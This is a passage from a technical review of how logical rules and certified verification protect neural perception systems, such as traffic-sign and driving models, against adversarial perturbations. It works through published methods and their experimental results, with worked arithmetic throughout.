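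Sets can also become too large to be useful. In the basic construction, all the concepts share one allowance for error. With an allowance of 10% and 21 concepts, as in the driving task, each concept gets less than 0.5%, so its set has to include many unlikely values. Bortolotti and colleagues propose another statistical method based on e-values that avoids this problem and lets the user limit the size of the set. An attacker could still make the network's predictions so uncertain that any set small enough to be useful omits the true value.

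### Hard rules or weighted rules

A hard rule, as in DeepProbLog, gives zero probability to every combination that breaks it, while a soft rule only makes such combinations less likely. A common method gives each soft rule a weight w and multiplies the probability of any combination that breaks it by e^(−w), before rescaling. The larger the weight, the closer the rule comes to a hard one.

Suppose a rule says that every stop sign is octagonal. One network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, and a separate network gives "octagonal" a probability of 0.01. If the two outputs are independent, the odds of a stop sign after applying the rule are

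0.9 · (0.01 + 0.99 · e^(−w)) : 0.1

These outputs could come from either a real stop sign whose shape the attacker has disguised or a speed-limit sign that the attacker has made the sign network misread.

| Weight of the rule | Probability of "stop sign" | If it is a stop sign | If it is a speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.35 | wrong | right |
| Hard rule | 0.08 | wrong | right |

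No weight on the rule gives the right answer in both situations, because the rule receives the same numbers in each. If the weight is low, the sign network's output determines the answer almost alone. A hard rule favors the more confident network, which is a poor way to choose when an attacker can make a network confident.

A hard rule excludes forbidden outputs completely, which a soft rule with a finite weight cannot do. In the backdoor experiments on driving, DeepProbLog never produced "forward and stop", whatever the trigger did to perception. A soft rule would have allowed that output if the network's evidence for it had been strong enough. But a hard rule makes no allowance for exceptions, such as a stop sign with a broken corner. Hard rules therefore suit statements that are true by definition, such as those of arithmetic, while soft rules suit generalisations about how things usually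 look.

### Passing on probabilities or only the most likely concept

Some systems pass the rules a probability for each concept. Others first round each probability to yes or no, which is faster and lets the designer use ordinary software for the rules. Rounding discards information about the network's uncertainty that would sometimes have changed the answer.

Suppose a vehicle with the braking rule approaches a red light behind another car. It brakes if the probability that it has a reason to brake is above 0.5.

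| Attack | Red light | Car in front | After rounding | Probability of a reason to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | brake | 0.995 |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.40 | accelerate | 0.64 |
| Strong | 0.05 | 0.05 | accelerate | 0.10 |

Under the moderate attack, each of the two concepts has a probability of 0.4, so the system that rounds treats both as absent and accelerates. The system that keeps the probabilities still brakes, because the chance that at least one of the two is present is 1 − 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.64. To defeat it, the attacker has to push both probabilities below about 0.29 instead of 0.5. The strong attack does this, and both systems accelerate. Keeping probabilities therefore protects against attacks that leave the network uncertain, but not against those that make it confidently wrong.

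The value 0.64 is also right only if the two doubts are independent. If glare on the windscreen caused both, they are closer to a single doubt, and 0.64 is too high.

Rounding is sometimes safer than passing on probabilities. Suppose a rule requires nine concepts to hold, and the network correctly gives each a probability of 0.95. The probability that all nine hold is 0.63, so the answer is "yes". If an attacker lowers each to 0.92, the product falls to 0.47 and the answer becomes "no". A system that rounds first would still answer "yes", because it rounds each 0.92 up to 1. Passing on probabilities lets small doubts add up, which helps when the doubts are justified but harms when an attacker has caused them.

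### One network, several networks or several sensors

A designer can add models that recognise other features of the same object, so that an attacker has to fool more than one model. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built an early system like this for traffic signs, described in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. A main network classifies the sign, and auxiliary models check features such as its shape and content. Because each auxiliary model is trained on labels for its own feature, this design also makes reasoning shortcuts less likely.

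Soft rules connect the models. Some features are sufficient for a class: if the sign has the word "STOP" on it, it is a stop sign. Others are necessary: a stop sign must be octagonal. To decide whether a sign is a stop sign, the system in effect calculates

score = bias ± weight of the main network + weights of sufficient features found − weights of necessary features missing

The main network's weight is added to the score if it predicts "stop sign" and subtracted if it doesn't. The answer is "stop sign" if the score is above zero, so the rules act as a weighted vote.

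Gürel and colleagues prove when this vote helps, using two rates for each auxiliary model. For the model that looks for the word "STOP", the truth rate α is the share of stop signs on which it reports the word, and the false rate ε is the share of other signs on which it does. For a model that checks a necessary feature, α is the share of other signs on which it reports the feature missing, and ε is the share of stop signs on which it reports it missing. The models don't have to be excellent, but α must exceed ε on both ordinary and attacked images.

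In a simplified case, the main network is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on attacked ones. There are n models of each kind, all with the same two rates, and both answers are equally common. Then

accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy is 51% for n = 1, 97% for n = 5 and 99.9% for n = 10.

The proof assumes that the models make their errors independently, given the true class and whether the image comes from an attacker. As with the majority rule over nine concepts, the result depends heavily on this assumption, because ten models that always fail on the same images are no better than one. The number of models matters less than whether one perturbation can fool most of them.

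Another theorem gives a condition that guarantees the whole system will outperform the main network, but meeting it can require many models, even if their errors are independent. Suppose half the images are attacked, and the main network is right on every ordinary image but only 5% of attacked ones. Auxiliary models with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 then meet the condition only if there are at least 11 of each kind. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, 22 models that look at the same small picture seem unlikely to fail independently.

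The experiments used 12 kinds of German traffic sign. The attacker could change each pixel by a limited number of the 255 brightness steps.

| Largest change per pixel | Main network alone | With auxiliary models and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.38% | 98.28% |
| 4 | 67.31% | 85.39% |
| 8 | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| 16 | 13.50% | 48.89% |
| 32 | 3.63% | 26.13% |

A main network that Gürel and colleagues had trained on images attacked with a budget of 8 also scored 71.76% at that budget, but only 93.72% on ordinary images. Adding the auxiliary models raised its scores to 81.58% on the attacked images and 96.79% on the ordinary ones. In a test with physical attacks on stop signs, such as stickers, the auxiliary models raised the accuracy of the ordinary main network from 5% to 87.5%. Every accuracy in that test, on both ordinary and attacked images, is a multiple of 2.5%, so it probably used only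 about 40 images of each kind.

These gains are large, but the white-box attacks in these tests targeted only the main network. The auxiliary models faced a perturbation designed for another model, so comparing the combined system with the main network alone favours the combined system. Gürel and colleagues also tried attacks without access to the models' internals. In some of these, the attacker trained a copy of the whole system and attacked the copy. That is closer to a fair test, but the attack is weaker than one that follows the gradients of all the models at once.

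The rule weights also depend on a setting for how common attacks are. The main tables use different values for different kinds of attack, but a real operator would have to choose one value in advance. When Gürel and colleagues compared 46 attacks with the setting fixed at one half, the system still outperformed the main network.

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends Gürel and colleagues' system, which passes only a yes or no from each model to the rules, by also passing on each model's confidence. A model with confidence z gets the weight ln(z/(1 − z)), so a model with confidence near 0.5 has little influence. Exact reasoning with many weighted rules can take exponentially long, so CARE trains a second network to approximate it, and the computation required then grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

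Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly under any perturbation up to a given size. Compared with the best earlier method, it rose from 36.0% to 61.8% for animals and from 24.8% to 73.6% for written words, but only from 83.3% to 84.4% for traffic signs, where the high baseline left less room for improvement. Words may benefit most because very few combinations of letters are words on the list, so a misread letter can be corrected using the others, much as a misread digit can be in RNPC, which permits only ten combinations. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much passing on confidence contributed. Zhang and colleagues also write that adding more models without rules to connect them brings little improvement.

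All these models still take the same image as input, and using separate networks does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. In Chen and Zhao's traffic-sign experiment, each attribute had its own small network, yet an attack on one attribute also impaired the others. Separate sensors provide stronger redundancy because changing the camera's pixels does not affect a laser measurement.

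Hallyburton and Pajic propose checking such data in two stages. The system first compares each sensor's description of the scene with general knowledge about how objects behave, and then compares the descriptions with each other. The second stage can catch an attack that the first misses, since a shifted van can look plausible if nothing else in the scene contradicts it. When the descriptions differ, the system has to decide whether noise or an attack caused the difference.

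Even separate sensors can share a weakness. If someone hangs a sheet over a traffic light, every camera will miss the light, and a laser scanner can't tell whether the lamp behind the sheet is red. A trusted radio signal from the light would not have this problem.

### Rules in training or in use

Rules applied only during training add no delay when the system is in use, but their benefit depends entirely on what the network learned from them.

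NeuroShield, the traffic-sign system by Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues, mainly uses its rules this way. It is based on ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and predicts which of 43 signs an image shows together with the sign's attributes. During training, the system pays a penalty if it is confident of a sign but not of the attributes that go with it:

penalty = −ln(min(1, product of attribute probabilities / class probability))

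The full version also gives more weight to the attributes the network gets wrong most often. Without this weighting, if the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, red 0.9 and octagonal 0.3, the ratio is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3 and the penalty is 1.2. But if an attack changes the predicted sign and all its attributes together, the penalty can be zero. In that case, only the ordinary comparison with the correct label corrects the network.

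A further penalty encourages the network to spread its confidence over all signs with the same attributes, such as all speed limits. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues argue that this makes mistakes easier to interpret. It may also help an attacker turn one speed limit into another, but they do not test this.

They combined these penalties with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The attacks were projected gradient descent and FGSM, a weaker method that takes only one gradient step. Both could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

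| Training | Ordinary images | FGSM | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.90% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| FGSM images only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM images and rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.68% |
| Gradient-descent images only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| Gradient-descent images and rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.0% |

The paper's main claim is that adding the rules to adversarial training raises accuracy by about 18 percentage points, from 45.0% to 63.1% against FGSM and from 38.65% to 56.0% against projected gradient descent. The second comparison is unsound because the network without rules recognises only 4.5% of ordinary signs, yet scores 38.65% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy against the best attack cannot exceed accuracy on ordinary images. This baseline's accuracy against the best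 attack is therefore at most 4.5%, and the attack used in the comparison missed most of its errors.

Adversarial training does not have to ruin a network like this. Gürel and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 93.72% accuracy on ordinary images with the same budget, although it distinguished only 12 signs and used a different design. The training of NeuroShield's baseline probably went wrong, and these figures don't show how much the rules would add to a baseline that works.

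The comparison with FGSM training is better because both networks recognise ordinary signs. The rules add 18.1 points against FGSM, a one-step attack, but only 7.7 against projected gradient descent, which is stronger. In another test, a version trained on FGSM images with a much larger budget of 0.5 reached 74% against FGSM and 25% against projected gradient descent. This gap suggests that the network had partly learned to resist the specific attack used in training.

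NeuroShield's classifier gives the final answer, so an attacker can target it directly, with no separate check to bypass. Projected gradient descent is therefore a suitable test if it is strong enough. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues do not say how many steps they used, and they report no attack adapted to their defence. The results justify testing the idea again with a stronger attack and a working baseline.

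Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for images that make a network break a rule, rather than any image that changes the class, and then retraining the network on them. For the rule "red and octagonal means stop sign", the search would look for a small perturbation after which the network still detects red and octagonal but no longer detects a stop sign. The network does not need to have learned these concepts as outputs, because simple classifiers attached to its hidden layers can extract them from what it has already learned.

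They prove that the set of outputs that count as a success is never larger than for an ordinary attack on the same class. They expect this to make the search more efficient, but the proof doesn't establish that. For this rule, every success is also a success for an ordinary attack on a stop sign, so the smallest perturbation that works is at least as large, and the search may well be harder. With the rule "if it isn't octagonal, it isn't a stop sign", the search can find images that the network still calls stop signs although it no longer detects an octagon, which an ordinary attack on the class would ignore.

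The work is a position paper that describes experiments on digits, traffic signs and photographs but has no results yet. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect that attacking concepts will generally be easier than attacking the logic that connects them. If so, retraining on rule violations would remove contradictions but leave the attacks that make the network get both the concepts and the class wrong without contradiction. It could even make a monitor that looks for contradictions less useful, because a network trained to be consistent may make errors that the monitor can't detect.

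### The choices compared

| Choice | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Outputs that break the rules, and some weak attacks | Strong attacks, which can make correct concepts wrong | Worked examples |
| Abstention | Answers that break the rules | Forced refusals, and false answers that obey the rules | Experiments, including an attack that used the rules |
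| Set of answers | False certainty on ordinary inputs | Attacks that make the network confidently wrong | Proof and experiments, but the proof doesn't cover attacks |
| Hard rules | Outputs that the rules never permit | Confident false concepts, and exceptions to the rules | Backdoor experiments |
| Soft rules | Some errors from exceptions or from one misled model | Any output with enough false evidence behind it | Experiments, mostly with attacks on one model |
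| Passing on probabilities | Attacks that leave the network in doubt about several hazards | Small changes that add up, and confident false concepts | Arithmetic |
| Several networks, one image | Attacks meant for one network | Perturbations that fool most of the networks | Proof that assumes independent errors, and experiments mostly with attacks on one model |
| Several sensors | Attacks on one sensor | Coordinated attacks, and real changes to the scene | Feasibility study |
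| Rules in training only | Some attacks, if combined with adversarial training | Outputs that break the rules, and stronger attacks | One study with a faulty baseline |
| Retraining on broken rules | Possibly, contradictions between concepts and class | Errors that obey the rules | Proposal without results |

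## What can be proved about the whole system

When an attack on a system fails, a better attack may still succeed. Certified robustness rules this out for a given input by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the decision. Software exists that searches for such proofs for neural networks, but a proof about the network alone does not establish whether the whole system's answer can change.

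Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of each of nine concepts stays at 0.9 or higher under every allowed perturbation. A rule that requires all nine to hold may still fail, because the product of their probabilities could be as low as 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Conversely, the verifier may fail to prove that the network keeps reporting a red light, even though the vehicle would brake for the car in front regardless. A proof about the whole system therefore has to account for what the rules do with the network's possible outputs.

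### Turning rules into arithmetic

Manginas and colleagues build on weighted model counting, a standard way to compute the probability that a logical formula φ is true. A model of φ is an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes φ true. The weighted model count adds up the probabilities of all the models:

WMC(φ) = Σ_{models ω} Π_{v true in ω} p(v) · Π_{v false in ω} (1 − p(v))

The driving rules have four variables (red light, car in front, brake and accelerate), so there are 16 possible assignments. Five of these satisfy the rules. In four of them the vehicle brakes, with any combination of red light and car in front, and in the fifth it accelerates with neither present.

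In the paper's example, the networks assign probabilities of 0.6 to a red light, 0.8 to a car in front, 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to accelerating. Braking and accelerating are the two options of a single choice, so the probability that the rules hold is 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.724. Applying the general formula literally would treat braking and accelerating as independent, multiplying the 0.7 for braking by another 0.7 for not accelerating, and give 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.2 ≈ 0.497. The two results fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold, so the verifier has to represent the choice in the same way as the system.

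Listing every assignment becomes impossible as the number of variables grows, so Manginas and colleagues first compile the formula into an arithmetic circuit, as DeepProbLog does. Replacing "or" with addition gives the right probability only if the two parts cannot both be true. For "red light or car in front", adding 0.6 and 0.8 gives 1.4, which is not a probability. The compiler therefore rewrites the condition as "red light, or no red light and a car in front", which gives 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.92.

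Compilation can be slow, but it happens only once. The system can then compute the probability for each new image in a single pass through the circuit. For the driving rules, the result is the score from the braking example, which is the probability of braking plus the probability of accelerating on a clear road.

### The worst case lies at a corner

Suppose the verifier has a range for each of the network's outputs under all allowed perturbations. It must then find the lowest score that any outputs within those ranges can produce.

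If the other probabilities stay fixed, the score changes linearly with one concept's probability, so it is lowest at one end of that probability's range. Moving each probability in turn to whichever end gives the lower score leaves every probability at an end. With n concepts, the ranges form a box with 2ⁿ corners, and the lowest and highest scores both occur at corners.

Take a frame that shows a clear road, with these ranges chosen for illustration: 0.05 to 0.20 for a red light, 0.10 to 0.30 for a car in front, and 0.20 to 0.70 for braking. Accelerating always has the remaining probability. The score falls as a light or a car becomes more likely and rises as braking becomes more likely, so one can find the right corners without a search:

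lowest score = 0.20 + 0.80 · 0.80 · 0.70 = 0.648

highest score = 0.70 + 0.30 · 0.95 · 0.90 = 0.957

The score stays above 0.5, so this calculation certifies the frame. It does not certify the action, since the probability of braking can lie on either side of 0.5.

Other rules, such as exclusive or, require a search. Making one digit more likely to be a 1 raises the probability of an odd number of 1s if the other digit is probably a 0, and lowers it if the other is probably a 1. The worse end of each probability range therefore depends on the other probabilities.

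### How hard an exact bound is

Manginas and colleagues conclude that computing exact bounds directly from the formula is NP^#P-hard. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, and #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula. The result means roughly that computing the bounds is as hard as a search in which every check requires solving a counting problem. Here the search is over corners, and the counting problem is the weighted model count at each corner.

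Compiling the formula once solves the counting problem, but the search over corners must be repeated for every image. Manginas and colleagues describe this search as NP-hard.

The argument is informal because it describes the search an exact method would perform but doesn't rule out a shortcut. An extreme case makes the conclusion plausible. Suppose an attacker fully controls some concepts, so that their ranges run from 0 to 1, while all the others stay at 0.5. Finding the highest possible score then means setting each controlled concept to true or false so that as many assignments of the others as possible satisfy the rules. Deciding whether some choice lets more than half of those assignments satisfy the rules is a textbook problem of this difficulty.

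### Interval bound propagation

Manginas and colleagues therefore accept bounds that may be too wide. They use interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for every pixel, from ε below its value to ε above it, and computes a new range after each operation. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together, and it multiplies ranges of positive numbers in the same way.

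The compiled circuit contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it can serve as a few extra layers at the end of the network. Manginas and colleagues export the combined system in a common file format for neural networks and give it to an existing verifier, auto_LiRPA. Earlier verifiers for neurosymbolic systems could handle control logic or ordinary programs, but not probabilistic reasoning.

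Every range contains all the values that the operation can produce, so the final range contains every score the attacker can cause. If the lower end of the final range is above 0.5, the decision is robust. The method cannot certify a decision that a perturbation within the budget would change.

It can, however, fail to certify a decision that is robust, because it ignores the links between quantities. In the clear-road frame, it treats braking (0.20 to 0.70) and accelerating (0.30 to 0.80) as if they could vary separately. The lower end of the score is then

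0.20 + 0.30 · 0.80 · 0.70 = 0.368

This would require braking to have probability 0.20 and accelerating 0.30 at the same time, although the two must add up to 1. The upper end, 1.38, is also impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The exact calculation certifies the frame, but interval propagation does not.

A similar loss occurs when one probability appears several times in a circuit. If p and q are the probabilities that two digits are 1s, the circuit for exclusive or computes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When p lies between 0.6 and 1, and q between 0 and 0.2, the lowest possible value is 0.56. Interval propagation gives 0.48, because it uses 0.6 for p in the first term and 1 in the second. Each digit's probability also contributes to many different sums, and these losses can accumulate.

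### How many sums can be certified

Manginas and colleagues tested the method on sums of two to six handwritten digits, with a network that reads 98% of single digits correctly. They compared interval propagation through the whole system with a hybrid method, which uses intervals for the network and then an exact solver for the rules. These are the results for a budget of 0.001 per pixel, with the average range for the probability of the correct sum:

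| Digits | Certified, intervals throughout | Certified, exact through the rules | Range, intervals throughout | Range, exact through the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 |

The hybrid method still uses wide ranges for the network, so the true share of robust five-digit sums may be higher than 78.31%.

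Most of the decline comes from addition itself. Unless errors cancel, a sum is safe only if every digit is. If each digit were independently certifiable with the same probability, the two-digit result would imply a probability of √0.906, or about 95.2%, per digit. The probability for five digits would then be about 78%, almost exactly the hybrid method's result. Part of the shortfall would exist without any attack, because a network with 98% accuracy misreads at least one digit in about 10% of five-digit sums. The loose bounds through the rules lower the result by only 1.6 percentage points.

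The exact solver needed far more time than interval propagation, which finished every experiment on one processor thread. With a budget of 0.01, the exact solver did not finish any sum of five or six digits within 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 threads. Manginas and colleagues also tried Marabou, a verifier that gives exact results. It could not process the whole system, and took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

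The certified perturbations are very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, too small for the file to store. Richards and colleagues attacked images of digits with perturbations up to 30 times as large.

### What the driving certificates cover

For the driving rules, Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds from 22 dashcam videos and kept the 3,143 frames in which the vehicle obeyed the rules. They trained the two networks on 80% of these frames and ran the verifier on the rest. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

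| Largest change per pixel | Certified frames |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Both networks were over 96% accurate on unaltered frames, so ordinary accuracy gives no hint of this collapse.

The verifier fails on a frame whenever the lower end of the range is 0.5 or less. This can happen because a harmful perturbation exists or because the computed range has become too wide, so the 0% does not mean that an attacker could break the rules on every frame. Manginas and colleagues write that the large networks, not the small circuit, account for most of the accumulated error here. Exact calculation through the rules gave nearly identical results.

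Attacking the uncertified frames would help to separate the two explanations. A successful attack would prove that a frame is vulnerable, and the remaining frames would stay undecided. Manginas and colleagues report no such attack. They suggest computing tighter ranges and using training methods that make networks easier to verify, which they expect would substantially increase the budgets the method can certify.

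Certifying a frame proves only that the networks' outputs still satisfy the rules, not that the vehicle still brakes at a red light. For a frame with a real red light, it would be more useful to prove that the probability of braking stays above 0.5. The same verifier could attempt this proof without using the rules, but a person would first have to label the frame as one in which the vehicle should brake.

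### Certifying sensors and weighted rules separately

Earlier research certifies systems with soft rules. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) present what they believe is the first study of certified robustness for such systems. They combine the outputs of neural networks, which they call sensors, in a Markov logic network, a probability model built from weighted rules.

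Their proof has two steps. The first finds a range for each sensor with randomised smoothing, the noisy-copy method from the discussion of decision margins. Here the system averages the sensor's probability over the copies instead of counting answers. If the average is g and the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation of length at most r keeps the average between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + r/σ)

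where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For g = 0.9 and r = σ/2, the range is 0.78 to 0.96. The formula requires no knowledge of the network's internal structure, so it also works for large networks. But it applies only to the averaged output, so the system has to run each sensor on many noisy copies whenever it makes a decision.

The second step carries these ranges through the rules. The probability of an answer is the total weight of the assignments in which the answer is true, divided by the total weight of all assignments. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of this fraction is at least as hard as counting, so their algorithm relies on a separate procedure to compute the two totals. It also lets the numerator and denominator have different perturbations, which makes the bound easier to compute but can make it looser.

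The paper illustrates this with a stop sign. Smoothing gives a range of 0.3 to 1 for the stop-sign sensor, and 0.9 to 1 for the sensors for the word "STOP" and for an octagon. The rules are that the word implies a stop sign and that a stop sign implies an octagon. Reasoning with these rules raises the lower limit for "stop sign" from 0.3 to 0.7, which is enough to certify the answer.

A calculation with hard rules shows how much this depends on the other sensors. In the worst case, the stop-sign sensor gives 0.3 and the other two give 0.9. Only four combinations obey both rules:

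| Word | Stop sign | Octagon | Probability before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 · 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.007 |
| no | no | yes | 0.1 · 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.063 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 · 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.027 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 · 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.243 |

The probability of a stop sign is 0.270/0.340, or about 0.79. If the same perturbation could instead lower all three sensors to 0.3, the probability would be 0.090/0.580, or about 0.16, which is worse than the 0.3 without any rules. The rules strengthen the proof only if the other sensors have narrow ranges under the same perturbation.

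This method allows for every sensor being at its worst at once, so it does not assume that the sensors fail independently. That makes the proof safe but often pessimistic, since there may be no single perturbation that can cause this case. Yang and colleagues report significantly higher certified robustness than the best existing methods on five data sets of images and text.

### Smoothing the whole system

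CARE, the 2022 system by Zhang and colleagues, avoids the second step by smoothing the sensors and the reasoning together. It runs every sensor and the reasoning component on each noisy copy of the input and returns the most frequent class. If that class is the result for a share p of the copies, with p above one half, then by the earlier formula for such votes, no perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer.

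Zhang and colleagues estimate p from 10,000 noisy copies of each animal photograph and 100,000 copies of each input in the other tasks. Their estimate is cautious and is too high at most one time in 1,000, so the certificates are statistical, unlike those from interval propagation. The certificates apply to the trained network that approximates the weighted rules, so the certified class can still conflict with a rule.

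These certificates remain valid even when sensors fail together, because the proof does not assume independent errors. If noise often causes errors in many sensors at once, the winning share falls and the certified size is smaller than it would be with independent errors.

In the animal task, the system had to distinguish 50 animals. It used 85 sensors for attributes such as "furry", further predictions for groups of animals, and 1,590 rules. CARE's certified accuracy on this task was 61.8% for perturbations of length 2. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this length can change four of the image's 150,528 values from one extreme to the other, or all of them by about 0.005 each.

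Certified accuracy at this size rose with the number of extra sensors and their rules, from 22.8% for the main network alone to 29.2% with ten sensors, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. A different training method for the main network accounts for the remaining 0.8 points. In a separate test with less noise, increasing an ordinary ensemble from three networks to 30 added only one or two points. The extra sensors seem to help because they learn to recognise different features, not merely because there are more of them.

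It is less clear how much the rules contribute. One baseline also learns the extra labels, but with a single network and no rules. At the same perturbation size, it reached 34.0% on animals, far below CARE. But CARE uses many separate networks, which could explain part of the difference. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning component with a simple linear classifier and found much lower certified accuracy. One row of those results is identical to a row for the single-network baseline, so the comparison may contain an error.

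On a fourth task, detecting malicious PDF files, the paper's summary gives an improvement from 22.6% to 54.5% when an attacker may change seven of a file's 3,514 yes-or-no features. The baseline with the extra labels but no rules reached 53.8%, so almost all of the improvement seems to come from the extra labels.

Certifying against larger perturbations also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. With a noise level of 0.25, CARE correctly classified up to 96.6% of unaltered animal photographs but could certify none of them against a perturbation of length 1. With a noise level of 1, it could certify 78.2% at that length, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 87.0%.
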